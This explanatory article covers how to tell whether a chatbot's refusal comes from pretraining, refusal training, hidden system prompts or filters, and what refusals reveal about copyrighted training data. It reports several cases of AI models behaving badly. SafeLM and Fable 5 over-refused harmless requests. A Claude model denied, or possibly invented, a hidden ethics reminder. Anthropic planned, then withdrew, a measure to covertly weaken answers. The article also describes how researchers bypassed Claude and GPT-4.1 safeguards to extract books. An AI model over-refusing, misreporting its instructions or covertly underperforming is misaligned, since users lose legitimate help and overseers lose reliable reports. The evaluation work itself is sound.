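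Other models received information without any extra charge. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date both times Parikh asked, with only 11 tokens billed for each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also gave the correct date both times, with 12 tokens billed. The date may have come from text that the provider did not bill for, or from another channel, such as data the server attached. For GPT-5, the source is more likely to be OpenAI than OpenRouter, because Willison got the same result from OpenAI's own API a year earlier.

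GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models also used 11 tokens but could not give the date, so the test that revealed GPT-5's hidden prompt does not detect one in OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI may have removed the whole prompt or only the line with the date.

Billed tokens give only a lower bound on the amount of added text, because the provider may not charge for all of it. The bill covers the caller's words, the template's markers and any added text the provider chooses to charge for. If a host removes 20 tokens from the standard template and inserts 20 of its own, the bill stays the same. A reminder that Anthropic attaches only to flagged messages would also not show up in the bill for a harmless question about the date.

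A large, constant surplus of tokens is therefore good evidence of added text, but a normal bill does little to rule it out. Small surpluses are harder to interpret because a different tokenizer also changes the count. Parikh traced a surplus of 3 or 4 tokens on one endpoint to a different model with its own tokenizer.

### Templates on open-weight hosts

With open-weight models, outsiders can calculate how many tokens a provider should bill for a message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter. They formatted their test messages with each model's official chat template, counted the tokens, and compared the result with the count the provider reported. The counts differed on 44% of the endpoints.

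That does not mean 44% of the endpoints had hidden instructions. Some hosts used a shorter template than the official one, some reported different counts for identical requests, and on others the difference varied with the message. Only nine endpoints added the same number of tokens every time. Five of those added just one token, which is more likely a stray space or marker than an instruction. The other four added 6, 7, 12 and 25.

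Even the 25 extra tokens may not be an instruction the host wrote. Recent Llama templates automatically insert the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. Wang and colleagues removed this block from their own counts because hosts may reasonably leave it out, so a host that kept it would show a surplus without having written anything. The endpoint with 25 extra tokens was serving a Llama 3.2 model, and the block is roughly that long. Parikh found the same surplus on three endpoints for Llama 3.3 70B, whose hosts more likely kept Meta's block than wrote prompts of exactly the same length. Because of the block, a Llama endpoint can also give a date without any instruction from its host.

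Parikh compared 95 endpoints with other hosts of the same models and found that 19 charged for more tokens, which suggests added text. Judging by their answers, 15 of the 19 still appeared to be running the model they claimed. However, small additions can mislead tests that compare text. Wang and colleagues gave five small models a system message consisting of one space, without changing their weights. A widely used equality test wrongly reported a different model in three of the five cases.

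### How much a prompt changes the answers

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, measured the effect of system prompts on 288,000 responses from four mid-range commercial models. For each of eight benchmarks they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated prompt that set a different task in the same field. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and calculated

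η² = variation between prompts / total variation.

On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation within a benchmark, excluding a benchmark of legal contracts for which the wrong data had loaded. The effect was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 42.9%, probably because different prompts led to different ways of setting out the steps. It was only 1.7% on MMLU, whose questions mostly have one accepted answer. A tester who suspects a hidden prompt can therefore reduce its influence by asking questions with fixed answers.

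The other 75.6% cannot all be attributed to the weights, because it also includes differences between questions and the randomness of sampling. The average also cannot be used to predict the effect of a 12-token prefix, because one of the three prompts set an entirely different task.

One added sentence in a prompt can change short answers a great deal. Chen and colleagues tested a method for recognising whether two deployments used the same prompt. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a true match scores higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task with short, structured answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, the AUC was 0.978. It fell to 0.547 when the second deployment's prompt began with a sentence asking for a formal academic tone. On MMLU, the same sentence made almost no difference.

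Rewording the entire prompt while keeping its instructions did much less harm, and scores stayed at 0.889 or above on all six benchmarks. The answers evidently depended more on the prompt's instructions than on its wording. An outsider may therefore be able to work out from ordinary answers roughly what a hidden instruction does, but its exact text is much harder to infer.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tried to recognise both models and prompts from everyday conversation. They had a chatbot of their own talk to six models under 40 system prompts, mostly about customer service. A classifier trained on word choice, character sequences and features such as punctuation then named the right model 98% of the time. (By "base model" White and colleagues mean the underlying model.)

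Prompts were harder to recognise, even when the classifier had been trained on labelled conversations from every candidate. It chose correctly between two prompts 91.4% of the time on average. It could almost always tell a prompt from its summary, but it told a prompt from its paraphrase less than 80% of the time. With many candidates at once, a fine-tuned language model reached only about 63% accuracy.

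An investigator will rarely have labelled conversations from a hidden prompt, so White and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model and prompt. They tested it on prompts it had never seen. With one conversation from each side, the AUC was 0.768, and at a threshold that wrongly matched about 10% of pairs of different agents, the classifier caught only 37% of true matches. With 50 conversations from each side, the AUC rose to 0.943, and the classifier caught 76% of true matches while wrongly matching 7% of pairs of different agents.

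The 98% is the accuracy of choosing among six known models. The 0.768 measures how well a score separates matching from non-matching pairs when every pair shares a model and the prompts are new, so the two figures should not be compared directly. A customer who saved 50 conversations before a suspected change and 50 after it would have a fair chance of detecting a new system prompt, but would not know what it said. A change of weights could also produce a mismatch, so the test alone would not show that the prompt was responsible.

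### A model's account of its own instructions

A model asked about its hidden instructions may deny ones that exist or invent ones that do not. *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders* (usize, 2026) describes a chat in which Claude's visible reasoning mentioned that an "ethics reminder" seemed to have triggered. When usize asked about it, Claude replied that there was no such thing, then gave inconsistent answers in later chats. usize suspected that a real reminder had told Claude not to mention it, but conceded that Claude might have made the reminder up, since repeated questions about one idea can produce a consistent fiction.

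usize thought it telling that the reasoning had mentioned the reminder before any question about it. But the model was Opus 4.7, and the prompt that Anthropic had published for it in April 2026 already listed an ethics_reminder among the messages Claude might receive. Claude could have taken the name from there without Anthropic having sent a reminder.

Parikh found that one DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint, while reasoning about its instructions, listed a line describing it as a model trained by Google, but its replies named DeepSeek. Parikh treated the line as weak evidence because models often invent instructions. Mistral's endpoint reported no instructions, despite its 12 extra tokens. That may have been true, since 12 tokens could be formatting, but the model's answer could not show whether there were hidden instructions.

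A model's explanation of a refusal can also be deliberately incomplete. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to give only the general principle when it declines a request for child safety reasons, and not to say which cues or tests led to the decision. The rule covers Claude's reasoning as well as its reply. Anthropic says this is to avoid teaching people how to reword the request, but it also prevents honest users from learning exactly why Claude refused.

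Even an accurate answer may come from the prompt. Anthropic includes the model's name and knowledge cutoff in Fable 5.1's prompt. If a user asks the app what it is and it answers "Claude Fable 5.1", that is direct evidence of what Anthropic wrote in the prompt, but only indirect evidence of which weights are running.

### What published prompts leave out

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat apps in August 2024, starting with three models (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). The published text is better evidence than a model's own account of its prompt because it comes from the company that wrote it. It also shows how much of an answer can come from the prompt. When Willison tried a request for a birthday banner that appears as an example in the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude's reply repeated the example's sentence about a "comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" almost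 word for word. Someone who had never seen the prompt might have taken the sentence for Claude's own invention or for memorized training text.

The prompt can also affect the facts in an answer. The Opus 5 prompt, which Willison (2026) quotes, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, and restored it on July 1. According to the notice, these events happened after the model's training data ended, and Claude knows of them only from the notice. A user who tried to estimate the training cutoff by asking the app about the suspension would therefore get a date that was too late.

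Some of the text remains unpublished. The Fable 5 prompt had included rules for when Claude could use a tool to end an abusive conversation. In September 2026 Willison noticed that the tool was missing from the Fable 5.1 prompt, yet the model could still describe detailed rules for using it. According to the model, the core prompt was followed by a further block for each feature that was turned on, such as memory, past chats, web search, file creation and ending conversations. Willison concluded that Anthropic had left crucial parts out of the published prompt.

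That conclusion rests partly on the model's own account, but Anthropic acknowledges that it does not publish some versions of the core prompt. The Fable 5.1 prompt also names five reminders without giving their wording. According to Willison, Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. A rule in the published prompt is therefore good evidence that Anthropic gives Claude that instruction in at least some chats. If a rule is missing, Anthropic may still be sending it in another block.

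The dates on published prompts can help separate the effects of a prompt from those of the weights. Anthropic introduced the Fable 5.1 prompt together with a new model, so a difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the app could come from either. But on January 18, 2026, it revised the prompt for Haiku 4.5 without releasing a new model. If users of the app saw a change in Haiku 4.5's behaviour that day and developers on the API did not, the new prompt would be the most likely cause.

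## Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can have four sources. The base model may already tend to decline such requests, refusal training may have made the underlying model decline them, an instruction in the input may forbid the answer, or a filter may have intervened. The underlying model writes the refusal itself in the first three cases.

One product can combine several of these. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, and separate classifiers monitor for suspicious activity. If a security researcher's request fails, either the model's training or a classifier could be the cause.

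### Base models that decline

Base models can refuse harmful requests before post-training. Researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training, since a base model just learns to continue text. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, and their chat versions refused 90%. The researchers counted only replies that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they probably missed some refusals that were worded differently.

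The prompts presented each request as part of a conversation with an assistant, and a polite refusal is a plausible way to continue one. Web text collected since late 2022 also contains many ChatGPT replies, some of them refusals. But ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests even though its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some said that it did not understand or did not know how. The post calls these "incompetent refusals". One guess in the discussion was that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common online.

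Several readers doubted that these were pure base models. Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Qwen 1.5's may have too. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. The objection does not explain LLaMA 1's refusals, and one critic withdrew a comment for that reason.

A base model's refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, an older model with public pretraining data, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them, often incompetently, when the prompt also described an assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers".

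The first words of a reply also affect whether the model refuses. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the opening of Olmo-3-7B's answers and let the base model continue. After "I'm sorry", it tended to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Other openings led to fewer refusals, or to more selective ones like those of the post-trained versions. Wang and colleagues linked these behaviours to different types of training data. The base model had evidently learned several ways of responding to a risky request, and a small change in the opening could determine which one it used.

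Some developers now deliberately include safety material in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. Attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time against one version and 1.01% against another, compared with 9.89% against a baseline without the reflections. Safety pretraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests. SafeLM, an earlier model of this kind, declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

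Companies rarely offer the base model alongside the finished assistant, so API users usually cannot tell how much of the assistant's tendency to refuse a request existed before post-training.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. In the 2024 tests, the base models refused 48% of the time and their chat versions 90%, a roughly tenfold increase in the odds of a refusal, from about 0.9 to 9.

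Refusal examples in training data can lead a model to react to words instead of meaning. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates each refusal into a stock statement and an explanation of why the request is harmful. The stock statements made models rely on superficial cues, so a question like "Where can I shoot a good photo?" could draw a refusal meant for questions about shooting people. Training on the explanations alone reduced these false refusals and kept safety comparable.

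Researchers have located refusal in models' internal activity. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models represent refusal separately from whether a request is harmful.

Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects should appear wherever a company serves those weights, whether in the app, through the API with an empty system prompt, or on another company's cloud. Because responses are sampled, the model may still refuse a request on some attempts and not others.

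### Instructions in the context

An instruction can make a model decline things that nobody would train it to refuse. A shop's chatbot may turn down a question about history because its system prompt limits it to products. In the lyrics case, the rule Willison found in the prompt of Anthropic's apps could have a similar effect.

An instruction can make a model refuse more often without mentioning refusal. Pythia 12B's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when researchers added a description of a helpful, polite assistant, probably because assistants in its training text often decline harmful requests. Post-trained models are probably less sensitive to such a description, but a harmless-looking persona in a developer's system prompt may still change how often they refuse.

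A refusal caused by an instruction should stop when the caller removes the instruction, though a caller cannot remove one that the provider adds to every request. The refusal should also tend to persist when the request is reworded, as long as the instruction still covers it.

### Filters and fallback

Commercial chatbots have used filters for years. When Claude 2 was its newest model, Anthropic said in *Identifiers of AI-generated material* that it ran classifiers on users' prompts and sometimes blocked the model from responding.

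Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, relies much more heavily on filters. Anthropic judged that the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology could help attackers, and added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to train other models on Claude's outputs). When a classifier flags a request in the apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and said at launch that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

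API callers see different signs of a blocked request depending on whether they have set up fallback. Without fallback, the request returns HTTP code 200, which normally means success, with the stop reason "refusal" and often no text. Anthropic also returns a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", though it can be empty. If the classifier acts after the model has started writing, the reply stops partway. With fallback, the first words can take noticeably longer to arrive because the wait includes the blocked attempt.

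The stop reason does not always show whether a classifier blocked the request, because "refusal" can also appear when the model itself declines (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A named category suggests a classifier, but an empty one could mean either a classifier or the model refused. A blocked request tends to fail again in the same conversation because the flagged text is still in the history. If the same question goes through in a new conversation, something earlier in the old one may have caused the block.

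A fallback to another model can lower the quality of answers without any refusal. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is offered to approved users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. Opus models completed the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, which probably explains at least part of the difference. A user who sees a sudden drop in quality on one topic should check which model answered before concluding that the requested model is weak there.

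*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming tool Codex sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. The user received a notice, and the API log named the substitute. After repeated flags, Codex could send all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2. In June 2026, OpenAI described a different process for GPT-5.6. An extra check delays the answer, which then either continues or is replaced by the message "This content can't be shown". Users can choose to retry on a faster, less capable model. OpenAI later extended the checks to ChatGPT, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

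An account's history can also affect refusals. After an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the GPT-5.6 checks on everything from that account, including questions on unrelated subjects. For the more capable cybersecurity models covered in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the API can return the error code "cyber_policy", sometimes partway through an answer, and OpenAI can suspend an organisation's access if too much of its traffic looks suspicious. Two testers who send identical prompts may therefore get different results because of what they or their colleagues sent earlier.

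Anthropic also planned safeguards that users would not have noticed. Willison (2026) quotes the document released with Fable 5, which described measures to make the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. The measures included changes to the prompt, the network's internal activity and a small set of weights, and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The model would have kept answering under its own name, but less well, so neither the stop reason nor the model field would have revealed the measures. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested, and its API documentation now lists a visible refusal category for such requests.

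### How often filters block harmless requests

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That number includes requests the company meant to block, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must have been lower. But the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student would have been blocked constantly.

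In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier after rewriting its rules to allow more everyday medical and educational questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

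Anthropic made its cybersecurity filter more precise with Fable 5.1 in September, and expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the decrease comes from a policy change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. The 60% figure does not give the chance that the filter will block a particular harmless request. Anthropic's billing suggests that mistakes are more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories. The company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including those in biology, because it measures few false positives in these categories. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

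A refusal can disappear without any change to the underlying model. When a biology question that Fable 5 used to block began to go through in August, the likely cause was the retrained classifier.

### Telling the sources apart

The table sets out what a user might see in each case. Most signs are only suggestive.

| Sign | Base model | Refusal training | Instruction | Filter or fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
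| Wording | Short, sometimes clumsy; may say it does not understand | Fluent, often with a reason | May repeat a rule or the product's limits | Fixed notice, empty reply or text that breaks off |
| Rephrasing | Depends heavily on the framing | A single word can matter | Little effect while the rule still applies | Can depend on earlier messages or files |
| API record | Usually an ordinary ending | Usually an ordinary ending | Usually an ordinary ending | Stop code, error or another model's name |
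| Delay | None expected | None expected | None expected | Sometimes |
| Quality | Uneven on most topics | No sudden drop expected | Depends on the rule | Can drop suddenly on one topic |
| App and API | Same, if the weights are the same | Same, if the weights are the same | Differ if the instructions differ | Differ if the filters or fallback settings differ |

The wording of a refusal is probably the easiest sign to misread. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Most models mainly said that the request was harmful or wrong. Other refusals gave no reason, claimed that the model was unable to help, or cited its rules. A model that mentions its "guidelines" may have an instruction in its input, or it may have learned the phrase in training.

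In 2% of cases, an API error showed that a filter had blocked the request. Counting errors misses any blocks that a provider returns as successful responses, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, so researchers also need to save the stop reasons to distinguish filter blocks from the model's own refusals.

### A worked example

Comparing the app with the API gives stronger evidence of where a refusal comes from than its wording does, and Bayes' rule shows how much stronger. Suppose a chatbot refuses a question in the company's app but answers it through the API with an empty system prompt. Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that before the comparison a user thinks the refusal has a 0.4 probability of coming from an instruction in the system prompt, 0.4 from training and 0.2 from a filter. "Training" here covers both pretraining and refusal training, which this comparison cannot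 separate.

The user then estimates how likely each source is to produce this pattern, given that the app refused. An instruction in the app's prompt is very likely to produce it, so it gets 0.9. A trained refusal should appear in both the app and the API, so it gets only 0.05, in case the API answered by chance in sampling. A filter gets 0.3 because companies can use different filters in different products, as OpenAI does in Codex and its API.

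Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.36 for an instruction, 0.02 for training and 0.06 for a filter. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives the new probabilities. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a refusal in both places.

| Source | Before | Chance that only the app refuses | After | Chance that both refuse | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
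| Training | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Filter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

When only the app refuses, the evidence favours an instruction over training by 18 to 1. If the API answered again when asked again, training would become even less likely. If a model trained to refuse had an independent 0.05 chance of answering each time, the chance of three answers in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. Repeating the request would not help separate an instruction from a filter that runs only in the app, and the ratio between those two would stay at 6 to 1. To tell them apart, the user needs another sign, such as a notice that the app has switched models.

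The user can infer much less from a refusal in both the app and the API. Training becomes the most likely explanation, but a refusal in both places is less than 1.4 times as likely under training as under a filter (0.95 against 0.70). The user also doesn't know whether the tendency to refuse came from pretraining or from refusal training. The low probability for an instruction depends on assuming that the provider rarely adds hidden instructions to API requests. If the chance that an instruction affects both the app and the API were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the probabilities would be about 0.28 for an instruction, 0.53 for training and 0.19 for a filter.

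### "Cannot" and "will not"

A refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to answer. The clearest case is a filter, which can block a request regardless of what the weights contain. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and the score was 93.18%, second on its list. When it counted the refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place.

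Neither number measures what Fable 5 knows. The difference of about 37.6 percentage points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the test. Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself, so it refused at most 44.4%. It was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered, but it could have scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on the ones it refused.

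Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks its cybersecurity filters. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its flagged requests go to that model. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would badly underestimate what its weights can do.

A refusal that the model writes itself can also mislead. The models in the study by Li and colleagues sometimes said they were unable to help. Such a statement may be a learned phrase, or it may be true, for example when the model has no access to a file or tool. Asking related questions that do not trigger the refusal can help show which is the case. Willison quotes a report that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the same code.

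Even an answer may not show the model's full ability. In the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, one evaluator said that on extremely harmful topics, models often gave weaker answers after testers got past a refusal than after testers fine-tuned them to help. The evaluator had no published data for this, but it is a reason to be careful about judging a model's ability from a poor answer that follows several refusals.

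Compliance is poor evidence that a model had no refusal training. Li and colleagues tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the models still complied at least partly with 21% of the harmful requests. Refusal training may not cover a particular request, or it may only make a refusal more likely. A company can also give approved users looser safeguards, so one person's answer does not show what someone else will get from the same model name. If a fallback was on, the answer may have come from a different model.

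## Copyright refusals and what they say about the training data

Copyright is a useful test of how much a refusal can reveal about the training data, because outsiders have other evidence. Anthropic publishes the rule it gives Claude about song lyrics and has described its training data in court. Researchers have measured how much copyrighted text some commercial models can reproduce.

### The rules on lyrics

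The user in the lyrics case may have encountered a rule introduced in September 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and added a long section on copyright that was not in the published prompt for Fable 5. As Willison quotes it, Claude must not reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part, and this includes a chorus or a melody written out note by note. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, regardless of what the user claims, and decline if it is unsure.

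After one refusal, Claude must also decline narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. Ten refusals in one chat are little more evidence than one, so a tester needs a new conversation for each attempt. The rule also covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song, presumably because Anthropic wants to stop people from passing off a famous song as theirs. A songwriter with an unpublished song could get the same refusal, even though those lines cannot have been in the training data.

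The section also applies to pictures that Claude draws with code. Claude may not copy a particular artwork, book cover or logo, or draw a known character, even in a new pose or style. In the prompt's example, a parent asks for a banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude replies that this is Sonic. Normally, a refusal that names a character the user only described would show that the model knows the character. But the prompt already names Sonic, so a tester would have to describe a different character.

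Users can check whether the prompt is responsible for a refusal by testing poems from either side of its 1929 cutoff. US copyright in works of that period lasts 95 years from publication, so by 2026 anyone in the United States could freely copy a poem from 1929 or 1930, but the prompt does not exempt it. If the app recites several poems from 1928 and refuses equally famous ones from 1930, while the API recites them all, the prompt is the likely cause. A model trained to respect copyright might also treat old and new works differently, but its refusals would be unlikely to start at 1929.

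Fable 5 may have had copyright instructions too, in the blocks that Anthropic does not publish. According to a response Willison got from Fable 5.1, these blocks include the model's citation rules, which would be an obvious place for limits on quoting.

Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence, because the section appeared within days of the news that two large music publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, were suing Anthropic over lyrics. This is conjecture based on the dates, and Anthropic already had reason to write such a rule because it had been fighting other publishers over lyrics for almost three years.

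OpenAI appears to have used a much shorter instruction. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt* reproduces what is supposedly ChatGPT's prompt from August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. It includes the line "Do not reproduce song lyrics or any other copyrighted material, even if asked." The text comes from a post on X, not from OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence than a prompt the company publishes itself. If the line is genuine, ChatGPT might refuse to recite a folk song that has been out of copyright for a century, because the line makes no exception for old songs.

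### The 2024 report of a caution in the API

Both prompts belong to consumer apps, so they should not affect developers who call the API. However, according to reports in 2024, Anthropic was adding a copyright caution to some API messages without showing it to the developers who sent them.

The evidence for this is weak. In *GPT-4o about Anthropic's mitigation strategy*, the blogger Pascal asked GPT-4o to explain a LinkedIn post and an image. According to GPT-4o, the post reported that people had found the added text by sending the API many unusual inputs. The image showed the text in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. GPT-4o described the decoded message as a warning against reproducing copyrighted material but did not quote it. The account is therefore a model's summary of someone else's post, and GPT-4o could have misread the image or guessed its meaning.

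Anthropic attaches reminders, including one called ip_reminder, to some messages in its apps. This makes the 2024 report more believable, but it does not show that Anthropic did the same on the API at that time, or what the caution's wording was.

A developer could test for such a caution by sending a request for lyrics and a harmless request of the same token length, then comparing the input tokens billed. An extra 50 tokens on the lyrics request alone would be good evidence of added text, but equal charges would not rule it out. If the report is correct, a refusal through the API with an empty system prompt could still come from an instruction.

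### Refusals without the app's rule

An instruction against reciting lyrics does not show that the model would recite them without it. Anthropic may have added the rule because Claude recited lyrics too readily, or to make an existing habit of refusing more reliable.

Claude refused lyrics requests long before the 2026 rule. In January 2024, Complete Music Update (2024) asked it to help write a new song about the deaths of Buddy Holly and the Big Bopper. Claude replied that it could not reproduce full copyrighted lyrics, though the prompt had not asked for them. In another chat that day, it wrote a song on the subject and said that it had avoided quoting existing lyrics, but one line contained "The day the music died", the best-known phrase from Don McLean's "American Pie". This is poor evidence that Claude had memorized the lyrics, because the phrase has become a common name for the plane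 crash that killed the two singers.

Anthropic did not publish its app prompts in January 2024, so an instruction could have caused that refusal as well. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested four commercial models through their APIs, where the instructions in the companies' apps did not apply. In those tests, run in August and September 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both refused to continue passages from books. Training is the most likely cause, but the tests could not exclude a filter or hidden instructions in the API.

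For Fable 5.1, a developer could send the same lyrics requests through the API twice, first with an empty system prompt and then with the copyright section of Anthropic's published app prompt. This would be a cleaner test than comparing the app with the API, which may differ in many other ways. If Claude recited the lyrics only in the first run, the section would be enough to cause the refusal. If it refused in both runs, something other than the app's prompt would be enough to cause it.

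### Refused lyrics that were in the training data

In October 2023, Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over lyrics to about 500 songs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), from a website that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises an April 2026 filing in which Anthropic said that it had trained Claude on the lyrics, along with billions of other copyrighted works. Anthropic also said that it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and had later strengthened them.

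By Anthropic's own account, it trained Claude on these lyrics and tried to stop Claude from reciting them. A user who took a refusal as a sign that Claude had never seen the lyrics would have been wrong.

The filing concerns the songs in the lawsuit, but Anthropic's later explanation suggests that many others were in the data too. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), the company told the court in September 2026 that it had to collect essentially all publicly available text to build a general-purpose model, and described the lyrics as a byproduct. Famous songs appear on many websites, so there is good reason to expect their lyrics in Claude's training data. That reasoning doesn't apply to a song released after Anthropic collected the data, but the app's rule would lead Claude to refuse that song too.

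A refusal adds little evidence about the training data because the app's rule depends on the type of work and its date, not on whether Claude has stored the text. Suppose Claude refuses 95% of requests for recent lyrics that were in its training data and 95% of requests for recent lyrics that were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule, a user who began with a 0.9 probability that the lyrics were in the data should still have 0.9 after a refusal.

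The two rates might not be exactly equal in practice, because a model might say that it does not know an obscure song. A tester can check this by asking for the lyrics to a song that does not exist. If the chatbot declines on copyright grounds, its refusals do not depend on having the text. If it replies that it does not know the song, it may be able to tell real titles from invented ones, though knowing a title is much easier than storing the lyrics.

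### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Earlier research had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had heavily memorized most of the books they chose. In that research, a short opening was enough to extract entire books from the version without instruction tuning.

For each book, the researchers gave the model a short piece of the opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. They compared the reply with the next passage of the book. If one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of that passage, they kept asking for more until the model refused, its output marked the end of the book, or they reached the limit on requests.

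They scored the results by near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall:

nv-recall = words of the book found in long near-verbatim runs / total words in the book.

Short matches do not count, since two texts can share a phrase by chance. A long match can contain small differences and still count. The denominator is the length of the book, so text the model invents between genuine passages does not lower the score.

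Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to bypass some of the models' safeguards. The table shows the scores for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Complied directly | nv-recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0% |

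Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, even though its weights held almost the whole novel. It then produced the most text. It also reproduced nearly all of a second book still in copyright and two that were not, scoring at least 94% on all four.

GPT-4.1 scored only 4.0% because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its score doesn't measure how much of the rest of the novel was in the weights. Even 4.0% is a substantial amount of text, about 3,000 of the novel's roughly 77,000 words.

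These were among the most successful runs. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments scored 10% or less, even though they had mainly picked books that another model was known to have memorized. Less famous books would probably score lower. The researchers also used different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, and they do not claim that the scores rank the models by risk.

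All four models are now old. By late November 2025, Anthropic had removed the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series from its app. The researchers had given the companies 90 days to respond, and when that period ended in December, their method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models may have memorized different amounts, and their safeguards may be harder to bypass.

### What a recited passage shows

A long exact match is strong evidence of memorization, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by guessing. Researchers often give a model 50 tokens of a known text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. If a model that has never seen the text gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, which is generous for original writing, its chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.5⁵⁰, or less than one in a thousand trillion. Its chance of getting a five-token phrase right would be about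 3%, so a match of a few familiar words is not enough to show memorization.

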